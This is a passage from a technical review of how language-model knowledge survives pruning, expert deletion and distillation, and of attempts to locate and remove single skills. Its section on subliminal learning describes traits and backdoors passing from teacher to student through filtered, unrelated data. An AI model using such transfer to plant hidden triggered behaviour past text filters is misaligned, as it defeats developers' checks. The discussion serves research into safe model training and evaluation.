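| School maths problems | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 26.8 | 14.2 | 2.3 |
| Following instructions | 10.4 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
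| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 11.6 | 56.3 | 323 | 9.3 | 11.9 | 162 |

Knowledge and maths scores fell, but instruction-following scores rose by 46% in the 1B model and 39% in the 3B model at the milder settings. At other settings, both models improved by about 75%.

Martra suggests that pruning may remove misleading patterns that the models had memorised, and that the neurons with a wide range of weights may be important for following instructions. A simpler explanation is that the pruned models might satisfy some of the test's instructions by accident. The test uses instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, which a damaged model that repeats a few words might satisfy. These models had no training in following instructions, and even after the improvement they succeeded only about 15% of the time.

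The heavily pruned models make this explanation more likely. Removing 60% of the 1B model's neurons made it much worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 11.6 to 323, yet it followed more instructions than the intact model. It's hard to see how such a damaged model could have become better at understanding instructions.

Martra also pruned a version of the 1B model that had been trained to follow instructions. Its score fell from 36.4% to 14.6%, almost the same as that of the model without instruction training after equal pruning. With 60% of the neurons removed, both versions scored 13.7%. Martra interprets this to mean that pruning removed what instruction training had added and left a more basic ability intact. But the scores would also converge if any badly damaged model scored about 14% on this test. Reading the models' answers, or scoring deliberately meaningless text,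 would help show which explanation is right.

A similar effect appeared in a truthfulness test that rewards a model for spreading probability over several true answers. The 1B model's score rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, while its score for picking the single best answer barely changed. Martra attributes the rise to less confident predictions rather than greater truthfulness.

The damage depends heavily on which neurons are removed. When Martra removed 10% of the 1B model's neurons, perplexity on a test of predicting a passage's last word rose from 5.4 to 17.9. With three other ways of scoring neurons, it rose to between 407 and 1,523. One possible reason is that Martra's chosen method protects neurons with a single extreme weight, which may have a general function like that of the super weights.

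### How a model chooses its experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router gives every expert a score for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

E₁(x) is the output of the first selected expert, and g₁ is the weight that the router gives it. Qwen3-30B has 48 such layers with 128 experts each. Every token passes through 8 experts per layer, or 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. If an engineer deletes an expert, the router sends the tokens that would have used it to the expert with the next-highest score instead.

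Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, delete the experts with the lowest values of this score:

REAP score = average of g × ‖E(x)‖ over the tokens for which the router selects the expert

Suppose one expert handles 10% of the tokens in the calibration text, with an average g × ‖E(x)‖ of 0.5, and another handles 0.1% of them, with an average of 2. The first ranks higher by how often the router selects it, but the second has the higher REAP score. The method is meant to protect specialists that are rarely needed but important when they are. It can't protect one whose speciality never appears in the calibration text.

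### What survives when half the experts are gone

Lasby and colleagues used this method to remove half of Qwen3-30B's experts. When they calibrated on code, the model's average score on coding tests fell only from 55.8% to 54.1%, but its average on general multiple-choice questions fell from 72.1% to 50.3%. When they calibrated on maths, its average on maths tests fell only from 88.7% to 85.7%.

The absence of general text from the calibration data explains little of that loss, because calibrating on ordinary web pages improved the multiple-choice scores only slightly. Keeping the experts that matter most for web text was not enough to preserve the knowledge, which suggests that it was spread over more than half of the experts.

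Coding performance depended much more on the calibration data. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on web pages instead of code, coding scores fell sharply, and several compressed models scored 0% because they couldn't produce coherent output. So some experts that contribute little to ordinary web text are essential for writing code. They may hold knowledge about programming or just be needed to produce text in the right form.

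Pruned models often fail at the form of an answer. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested compressed models on tasks from a web-hosting company. With half its experts deleted, Qwen3-30B kept 99.1% of its score on tasks such as sorting products into categories, but only 70.3% on writing marketing text and email templates. In the email task, about 90 to 95% of each significant loss came from basic failures such as invalid formatting, broken page layouts or text that never ended. The calibration data included these tasks, but only 8.7% of its tokens were the model's answers, and the rest were instructions and requests.

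Experts don't appear to be spare copies of one another. Rasymas and Kvedaras also tried merging experts, which averages each unwanted expert into a similar one that remains. This should do little harm if the experts are nearly identical. With a quarter of its experts removed, Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its score on the writing tasks after deletion, but only 62.5% after merging. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two experts can do the same job with different weights, and averaging those weights could ruin both.

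### Subjects or surface features

Routing makes experts less likely to divide knowledge neatly by subject, so deleting "biology experts" is less likely to remove dangerous biology. The router chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so a sentence about viruses passes through many experts. An expert could specialise in biology, but it could also specialise in brackets, Latin word endings or the start of a sentence.

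The results for code fit either idea, since code differs from web pages in both subject and form. Rasymas and Kvedaras describe research in which switching off language-specific experts in late layers made a model's output language less consistent. At least some experts therefore seem to depend on the form of a text.

Rasymas and Kvedaras report that calibrating on English alone preserved ability across seven languages in one expert-pruned model, but that in their earlier work English calibration weakened the ability to use Lithuanian. This suggests that experts specialise differently in different models.

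A better test would hold the style of the text constant. Researchers could calibrate one copy of a model on biology textbooks and another on history textbooks in the same language, delete half the experts from each, and test both copies on both subjects. If each copy still did well on the subject it was calibrated on but badly on the other, that would be good evidence that the experts are divided by subject. If both copies got worse by about the same amount on both subjects, the experts probably depend more on features that the textbooks share.

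### Which unit separates knowledge best

Experts look like the most separable of the three units. Each expert in Qwen3-30B has about 5 million weights, far fewer than a layer, and the choice of which experts to keep can determine whether the pruned model writes any working code. Layers seem to correspond more to stages of computation than to subjects, since deleting a few can ruin maths of every kind. Neurons are smaller still, but Martra's method ignores what each neuron responds to, so its results can't show whether a better selection would isolate a subject.

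Even experts separate only broad kinds of ability. The pruned versions of Qwen3-30B that could still write code had lost much of their general knowledge, so they are a poor example of how to remove one dangerous subject. To show that such a subject can be separated, researchers would have to delete only the experts the model uses most for that subject, then check that the model loses it and keeps closely related ones.

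## What distillation passes to another model

A distilled student can start with none of the teacher's weights, whereas a pruned model keeps some of the original ones. If such a student learns an ability from the teacher's outputs, the ability doesn't depend on the teacher's particular weights. As with rounding, though, this doesn't show where in the teacher the ability is stored.

### What the teacher's probabilities contain

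A language model gives every possible next token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. In distillation, both models often divide their scores by a number called the temperature first. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

Suppose a teacher model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a score of 10, "Lyon" 6 and "banana" 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.004%. At a temperature of 2, they are 88%, 12% and 0.6%, so the unlikely tokens have more influence on the student. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' temperature-adjusted probabilities, multiplied by the square of the temperature. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) explains that this multiplication keeps the relative influence of the teacher's probabilities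 and the right answers roughly constant when the temperature changes.

Ordinary training text shows a model only that the next word was "Paris". The teacher model's probabilities also show that "Lyon" is far more plausible than "banana", which is a clue to what Lyon is. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory of "dark knowledge", in which the useful information lies in the ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers, but notes that researchers still disagree about why distillation works.

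The teacher's probabilities can even pass on things missing from the student's training data. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, had teachers memorise random data, which contain no pattern to learn. They trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the examples and tested them on the rest. The students did better than chance and in some cases got every answer right.

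For example, if a teacher's output is a weighted sum with 1,000 weights, its exact outputs on 1,000 suitably varied inputs are enough to solve for every weight, and so to predict its output on any other input. A thousand yes-or-no answers would leave many sets of weights possible. In a deeper network, different sets of weights can compute the same function, so a student could match the teacher on every input without having the same weights.

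### Where a student starts

A student's starting weights affect what we can conclude from its success. If the student starts as a pruned copy of the teacher, the weights it inherits can matter a great deal. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared a version of Llama-3.1-8B pruned to 4 billion weights with a network of the same size trained from scratch. After 30 billion tokens of training, the pruned copy averaged 68.6% on a set of standard tests, while the network trained from scratch averaged 55.5%.

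Developers can also train a student on text the teacher wrote. This text contains the tokens the teacher produced but not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach to pass the abilities of its reasoning model R1 to existing language models. Such a student has different weights from the teacher, but it may have had some of these abilities before this training.

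### How small a student can be

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and measured how well they predicted ordinary text. In simplified form, their results followed this formula:

student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor g grows as the teacher gets better relative to the student. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss.

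A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second, and beyond some point the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models from the company Mistral, also found that a stronger teacher didn't produce a stronger student during initial training, although it helped in later stages.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training does at least as well as distillation if both have enough text or computing power. So distillation can help a small model reach its limit sooner, but it doesn't seem to raise the limit. We would expect this if the number of weights restricts how much a model can store.

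The formula describes average performance on ordinary text, but much smaller students can retain particular skills. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the scores of R1 and its students on two sets of competition maths problems. AIME is the harder set.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Distilled student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% |
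| Distilled student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Distilled student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Distilled student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, no distillation | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% |

The smallest student has about 1/450 as many weights as R1, yet it kept 86% of R1's score on MATH and 36% of its score on AIME. The last row shows a model that DeepSeek trained from the same starting point as the largest student, but by rewarding correct answers instead of using R1's text. It did much worse than that student on AIME, so training on R1's text helped more than this reward training did.

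It's harder to tell how much of the students' skill came from R1. The two smallest began as Qwen models that already specialised in maths. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training just 13 numbers raised a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to 91% on school maths problems. At 16 bits each, these numbers hold at most 208 bits, far too few to hold a method for solving the problems, so the model must already have had most of the ability. That result used reinforcement learning. Training on examples, which is how the R1 students learned, needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score, so those students may have learned more. Still, they are weaker evidence of what distillation passes on than students that start from random weights.

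### Facts and reasoning in small students

Facts seem to need more weights than maths skills do. Mistral made its Ministral models by repeatedly pruning a parent model with 24 billion weights and training each smaller version to match the parent's probabilities. TriviaQA and Natural Questions are closed-book tests of factual recall.

| Test | Parent, 24 billion | 14 billion | 8 billion | 3 billion |
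|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Natural Questions | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Short programming tasks | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| Competition maths problems | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

The smallest model kept 75% of its parent's score on TriviaQA and 64% on Natural Questions, but it did better than its parent at maths. Copying alone can't explain that improvement, so the training text must have helped too. That improvement is therefore better evidence of how much maths fits into 3 billion weights than of how much the parent passed on.

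Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a larger gap in the R1 student with 1.5 billion weights. It scored 64.9% on MATH but only 12.7% on TriviaQA and 7.4% on Natural Questions. GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion weights, scored 80.9%, 60.1% and 30.7% on the same tests. The student thus had 80% of the larger model's MATH score but 21% of its TriviaQA score. Ma and Hewitt limited the length of the student's reasoning, which may be why its MATH score is below the 83.9% in the earlier table.

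Size alone can't explain such poor recall. The smallest Ministral model has only twice as many weights as the R1 student and scored 59.2 on TriviaQA, although the two teams ran the test differently. A model specialised for maths may have known little trivia to begin with, and R1's worked solutions were unlikely to teach it much more.

A wider comparison supports the idea that storing more facts takes a larger model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 93 open models on about 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure, and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. In a similar set of 100 models released between 2023 and 2026, newer models did no better on the factual questions than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. But on a difficult science test that requires reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points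 a month. The models included members of Google's Gemma family, some of which are distilled. If distillation let small models store many more facts, we might expect the newer ones to answer more of the factual questions correctly.

However, some students, such as the Minitron and Low-Rank Clone models described earlier, lose reasoning first. He and colleagues identified poor starting values as one reason, and short training may be another. One Minitron student trained on about 94 billion tokens, while the Ministral models trained on 1 to 3 trillion. A small model may therefore have room for reasoning but need long training, or a good starting point, to recover it.

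Poor training can also make a student lose knowledge that it has the capacity to store. Cheng and colleagues trained existing Gemma models on text from a teacher, keeping total training constant. When the students saw the same text about 12 times, their loss on questions that combine several facts rose by between 0.29 and 4.85 nats. With nine times as much distinct text, it fell by about 1 nat. On two other question sets, including TriviaQA, the extra text reduced the harm but didn't produce a gain.

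### Exact text and shared mistakes

A student can learn to predict text nearly as well as its teacher without memorising the same passages. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a teacher, a smaller student and an ordinary model of the student's size on the same text. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, produced the next 50 exactly.

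In the OLMo-2 family, the student closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap in loss between the ordinary model and the teacher. But it memorised only 0.09% of the passages, compared with 0.40% for the ordinary model and 8.90% for the teacher. In the Pythia family, the teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of these. Students trained on text written by the teacher memorised 2.7 times as many such passages as students trained on its probabilities.

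These results are compatible with those of Behrens and Zdeborová. A teacher's probabilities can contain enough information to reconstruct what the teacher has memorised, but a much smaller student won't necessarily learn all of it.

Training on text written by another model may also pass on that model's mistakes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* looked at questions about rare facts that two models both got wrong. Models from different companies usually had no wrong answers in common, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o and several other models on 36 to 50% of these questions. One possible reason is that Baidu trained it on text from a mixture of other models.

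### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can pass on a trait even when the training data never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025. In a typical experiment, they gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed explicit references to owls, trained a student model on the rest, and asked it about its favourite animal. The student's answers shifted towards owls if it came from the same base model as the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts that Cloud's team found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights.

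Their explanation depends on the shared starting weights. In a simplified version, δ is the small change to the weights that gives the teacher its preference, and J is a table of how much each output on the number prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then shift by about Jδ. If a student with the same starting weights takes a small step, of size η, to reduce its squared error in matching them, its weights change by:

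Δ = η × Jᵀ(Jδ)

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is:

δ·Δ = η × ‖Jδ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher. If a small training step increased the teacher's preference for owls and affected the numbers at all, the student's preference for owls also increases slightly.

A hypothetical model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its answer to a number prompt is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. The teacher raises a to 1, so its answer becomes 1. A student that starts from the same zeros learns to give that answer by raising both weights to 0.5, and so acquires half of the teacher's preference. In a different model, the preference might still be a but the answer might be b + c. Training that model on the same numbers would change only b and c, and its preference for owls would stay at zero.

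The preference for owls passes to the first student because numbers and owls share weights in the same way in both the student and the teacher. This is the entanglement described in the first section. A person or an unrelated model may find nothing about owls in the numbers, so checking the text for references to owls won't reliably stop the preference from passing on.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share starting weights, because the student must connect the same patterns in the numbers to the same preference as the teacher does. Two months later, Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer between models that didn't share starting weights. They trained many students on number sequences and compared each with a control student, whose teacher had no special preference. The table shows their results for Pythia models with 160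 million weights.

| What the teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training text, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller. But chance alone doesn't explain the effect, because 5,010 students in the last row beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 586. Preferences also passed between models of different sizes and designs.

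Part of the signal can be as simple as which numbers appear most often. Tang and colleagues made sequences that matched the frequencies of the teacher's numbers but were otherwise random. These sequences preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer between identical models in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Those probabilities included ones for animal names, even where the text mentioned no animals. Leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer between identical models and almost eliminated it when a small Pythia model taught a larger one. Much of the transfer between different models therefore seems to be ordinary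 information about animals, contained in the probabilities, where a filter on the text can't detect it.

Sharing all the weights doesn't guarantee strong transfer either. Early in Pythia's training, teachers could acquire an almost perfect preference but passed little of it to identical students through numbers. Transfer increased sharply later in training. The gradient argument allows for this because it establishes the direction of the student's change but not whether it will be large enough to matter.

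Most of these detailed tests used small models and harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reviews other experiments in which models passed on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can also pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of ordinary questions, although such answers could contain more recognisable hints than lists of numbers could.

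The trait may be easier to locate than the weights that carry it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes evidence that an instruction to love owls acts much like adding a single direction to the model's internal numbers, and that the student learns a similar direction. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits often become stronger too, as we would expect if their directions overlap. Researchers can also identify the acquired trait without seeing the student's training data, by comparing the student's weight changes with the base model's directions for individual words.

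## Attempts to find and remove one skill or body of knowledge

Distillation and most compression methods are designed to keep everything a model can do. Researchers can instead choose one skill or subject, look for the parts of the model responsible for it, and delete either those parts or all the others. This works better for some targets than others. Switching off five attention heads can remove much of a model's ability to do school maths, but the same kind of search in an 8-billion-weight model found no small group of heads responsible for its hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

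### Scoring the parts of a model

Scoring each part by switching it off is slow in a large model. Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 feed-forward neurons, so it would take 131,000 tests to see how the loss changes without each one. Michaud and colleagues therefore estimate the scores from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight:

estimated score = | sum over the part's weights of (gradient × weight) |

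The same gradient gives an estimated score for every part of the model, so this method needs far less computation. But the estimate treats the loss as a straight line, which can make an important part look useless. Suppose the loss is 1 + (w − 2)² and training has brought the weight w to 2. Setting w to zero raises the loss from 1 to 5, but the gradient at w = 2 is zero, so the estimated score is zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logarithms of the estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons, but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream.

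### Two skills in one small network

Michaud and colleagues first tried to separate skills in small networks, where they controlled what there was to learn. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, made up of six control bits and eighteen task bits, three for each control bit. When one control bit is on, the network has to classify the number of ones in that bit's task bits as odd or even. When three control bits are on, it has to do the same for all nine of their task bits together. For example, the groups 101, 100 and 111 contain even, odd and odd numbers of ones, so the total is even.

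Networks seem to need training on the simple problems to learn the combined one. In a harder version with four groups of four bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined problem when they were also trained on each group separately, while none of 40 learned it when trained on the combined problem alone. If some real skills are learned this way, developers may have to train a general model first and then extract a narrow one from it.

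For the pruning tests, each network learned two unrelated combined skills, one for the first three control bits and one for the last three. To try to remove the second skill, the researchers deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first, removing as many as they could while brief retraining still restored the first skill. The second skill disappeared permanently in some networks, but in others a little retraining brought part of it back. Some neurons mattered for both skills, although the skills had no task bits in common.

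The random seed, which sets a network's starting weights, strongly affected how entangled the skills were. Pruning could separate the skills in one network but not in another of the same size trained on the same problems. Success in one language model therefore doesn't guarantee success in another, even a nearly identical one.

Further training with a penalty on the weights worked much better. The network trained only on the first skill, and the penalty added this amount to its loss:

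penalty = λ × the sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

The square root gives the length of a neuron's list of weights. This penalty pulls every neuron towards zero with the same force λ, however small its weights are, so a neuron that doesn't help with the first skill shrinks to zero. A penalty on the squared weights would pull less as they shrank. After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune the network further than before without losing the first skill, and retraining no longer recovered the second skill at any sparsity.

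The penalty trains the network to perform the first skill with fewer neurons and lets everything else decay, so it doesn't show that the two skills had separate neurons all along. This suits someone who wants to keep one skill, but someone removing dangerous knowledge would have to include in the further training the thousands of other subjects they want to keep. Michaud and colleagues also mention gradient routing, which controls where the network stores knowledge during the original training.

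### Python in a language model

The same team then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B into a Python specialist. They deleted the neurons and residual stream dimensions with the lowest estimated scores on Python files, then trained the pruned model on more Python. Pruning quickly raised the model's loss, but further training quickly brought it back down. For a given amount of training data, pruning and retraining gave better small Python models than training from scratch or distilling a student from an 8-billion-weight teacher.

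The choice of which parts to delete mattered little after recovery training. The researchers compared their selection with a random one, removing half the neurons and a fifth of the stream's dimensions each time. The model with selected deletions was better at first, and after 5,365 steps of recovery training it matched the original model's loss of about 1.3 nats. By then, the model with random deletions had reached 1.301. The researchers concluded that the model doesn't seem to have distinct "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that they could identify with their scores.

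This is weaker evidence against localisation than it looks. The estimated scores for stream dimensions were almost unrelated to the true ones, so that part of the "selected" pruning was close to random. The selected model's early advantage suggests that the scores did identify something useful, but that thousands of steps of training on Python could replace it. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which deletes parts in order of score, is simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so it is unknown whether those models had lost their knowledge of history or biology.

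### Comparing two kinds of text

A neuron that matters for Python may matter just as much for everything else. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, allow for this by comparing two datasets, one for the ability they want to remove and one for the abilities they want to keep:

score = average activity on the forget set / (average activity on the retain set + a small constant)

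Activity here means the absolute size of the neuron's output. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on ordinary text scores about 6, while one that averages 2 on both scores about 1, so the method deletes the less active neuron first. It removes 2% of the neurons at a time and recalculates the scores after each step, in case other neurons have taken over the function of those removed.

In an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights, this cut accuracy at predicting code by about 80% and accuracy on general text by about 20%. With a gentler setting, the drops were about 35% on code and 5% on general text. So the two abilities were partly, but far from completely, separate. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

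Models also differed in how well their neurons separated code from general text. In a small OPT model, pruning feed-forward neurons produced a gap of up to 59.6 points between the losses on code and on general text. In a Pythia model of similar size, the gap reached only 46.2 points. OPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to encourage spare copies and make separation harder. They now suggest that it makes neurons more specialised, though the two models differ in other ways too.

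They didn't retrain their pruned models to see how fast the ability to write code returned, because of the cost. They also say pruning may have removed the ability to handle text laid out like code, rather than any knowledge of programming. Their experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities because code looks so unlike prose.

### Skills that depend on a few attention heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found much cleaner separation by looking at attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. Instead of testing each one, the researchers switched off random groups of heads, measured the model's accuracy each time, and fitted this formula:

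accuracy ≈ baseline + the sum of the effects of the heads that are off

The fitting method pushes most of the effects to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter for any one skill. About 100 to 200 tests were usually enough. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off the five heads with the most harmful effects. "Other" is the average change on four general tests.

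| Skill | Llama-3.1-8B: skill | Llama-3.1-8B: other | Qwen-2.5-7B: skill | Qwen-2.5-7B: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | −40.6 | −1.0 | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Short programming tasks | −11.7 | −0.7 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Swearing | −80.0 | −0.5 | −61.2 | −0.3 |
| Rhyming | −18.3 | −2.7 | −27.7 | −3.6 |

Removing the maths heads, which the team had found using school maths problems, also lowered Llama's score on simple arithmetic by 60.2 points, so the heads were not specific to one test. Two of them, both studied in earlier research, accounted for most of the drop. One tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

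A model that can't fetch the two numbers will fail at addition even if its knowledge of addition is intact, so the failure doesn't show that this knowledge was lost. Bair and colleagues found that the heads were necessary but not nearly sufficient, since a model that kept them and lost most of its other heads did poorly at the task. They also found a few heads in the first two layers that almost everything depends on. With one of these removed, Llama's scores fell by 81 points on maths and 38 on the general tests, and it often repeated itself.

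They ran the same search on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads for the three subjects overlapped, and no method they tried produced a large drop in the score. In two smaller Llama models, one or two heads accounted for most of the score. But switching off one of these heads also reduced accuracy on MMLU to about the level of guessing, without harming performance on other language tests. The heads apparently handled multiple-choice exam questions, whatever the subject. A developer who looked only at the WMDP score could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that the hazardous knowledge had been removed.

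### Heads that get in the way

Switching off attention heads can also improve a model's performance on a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched three models with about 3 billion weights each for groups of up to three heads whose removal raised the score on a chosen task. They picked the heads using one set of examples and tested the effect of removing them on another. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 13.1 points in all twelve combinations of model and task that they report. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where SmolLM3 improved from 70.4% to 83.5%.

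They offer a possible explanation in a very simple attention model that learns two tasks. Both tasks share an input U, whose ideal weight is 0 for task A and a for task B. Training equally on both tasks gives a weight of a/2, which leaves each with a squared error of a²/4. The team proves that, from small random starting weights, training puts nearly all of this weight in a single head. With three heads, there is a 4 in 9 chance that this head carries nothing else that either task needs. In that case, deleting the head reduces task A's error to almost zero but raises task B's to about a², an increase three times as large as the reduction for task A.

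It is unknown whether this explains the gains in real language models. But this reveals a weakness in the scores that Michaud and colleagues used, which ignore whether a change in loss is good or bad. A neuron that worsens Python predictions gets the same high score as one that improves them by the same amount, so the method would keep both.

### Weights that few texts use

Neurons and heads are convenient to delete, but a skill may depend on directions that cut across them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, look for such directions using the information that the gradient misses. If we move a model's weights by a small distance δ in some direction, the loss changes by about:

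change in loss = slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

Near the end of training, the average slope of the loss is close to zero, so the harm done by a small change to the weights depends on the curvature. A passage that a model has memorised word for word tends to have high curvature in some direction, because a small change is enough to spoil the recitation. But the sensitive directions differ from passage to passage, so they look flat when averaged over a lot of text. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage and zero for 999 others has an average curvature of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1. The directions that remain curved after averaging are those that many texts share.

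Calculating every curvature in a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation. For each weight matrix, they record which patterns tend to occur in its inputs and which patterns of change in its outputs affect the loss. They then rewrite the matrix as a sum of pieces of the form uvᵀ, each connecting one input pattern v to one output pattern u. The table that stores a fact in the associative memory has the same form. They estimate each piece's curvature by multiplying the strengths of its input and output patterns. They keep the pieces with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

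They made this edit in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. The share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to delete, did almost as well on the passages, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

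The damage to other abilities was uneven:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell more when the model answered from memory than when it answered from a supplied text, as Jin and colleagues had found with undirected pruning. The maths errors were often in the calculation. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out exactly the same reasoning as the original and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. But its score on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

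Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the arithmetic result. The model may have memorised many sums as facts, or exact calculation may need easily disrupted mechanisms that few other tasks use. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their method, because it measures how widely a direction matters, not what it does.

Common facts survived better than rare ones. The model's accuracy at naming who runs a company fell by 78%, while its accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are probably rare in training text, so an edit like this might remove some of them, but it would also remove many harmless rare facts. The researchers don't claim the deletion is permanent, and expect that further training could restore the deleted memories.

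### Whether finding a fact shows where to change it

All these methods assume that the place to change a fact is where it appears to be stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption using causal tracing, a popular way of locating facts. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned a probability of 92.3% to "Seattle". When the researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", this fell to 0.1%. They then copied the original internal numbers back into the noisy run, a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers makes "Seattle" probable again, those layers were carrying the information.

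The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and then tried to overwrite each fact with a false one at several layers. The editing method, ROME, treats a feed-forward matrix as an associative memory and adds a new key-value pair to it. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

Tracing a fact to particular layers did not show where edits would work best. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative, at −0.13, in layer 6, the usual place for such edits. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

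However, ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers then looked for a connection in four other versions of the problem, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped to predict success in only one, where the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, much as tracing itself does. Even in that version, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

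One possible explanation is that an edit can work without altering the original fact. In an associative memory, a strong enough new value added for the same key outweighs the old one, and a later layer could override an earlier layer's answer in the same way. Tracing may therefore be right about where the information is, even though it is a poor guide to editing. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the old fact is gone. A fairer test of locating methods would need a model in which researchers already know which weights hold the fact.

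### One fact in several wordings

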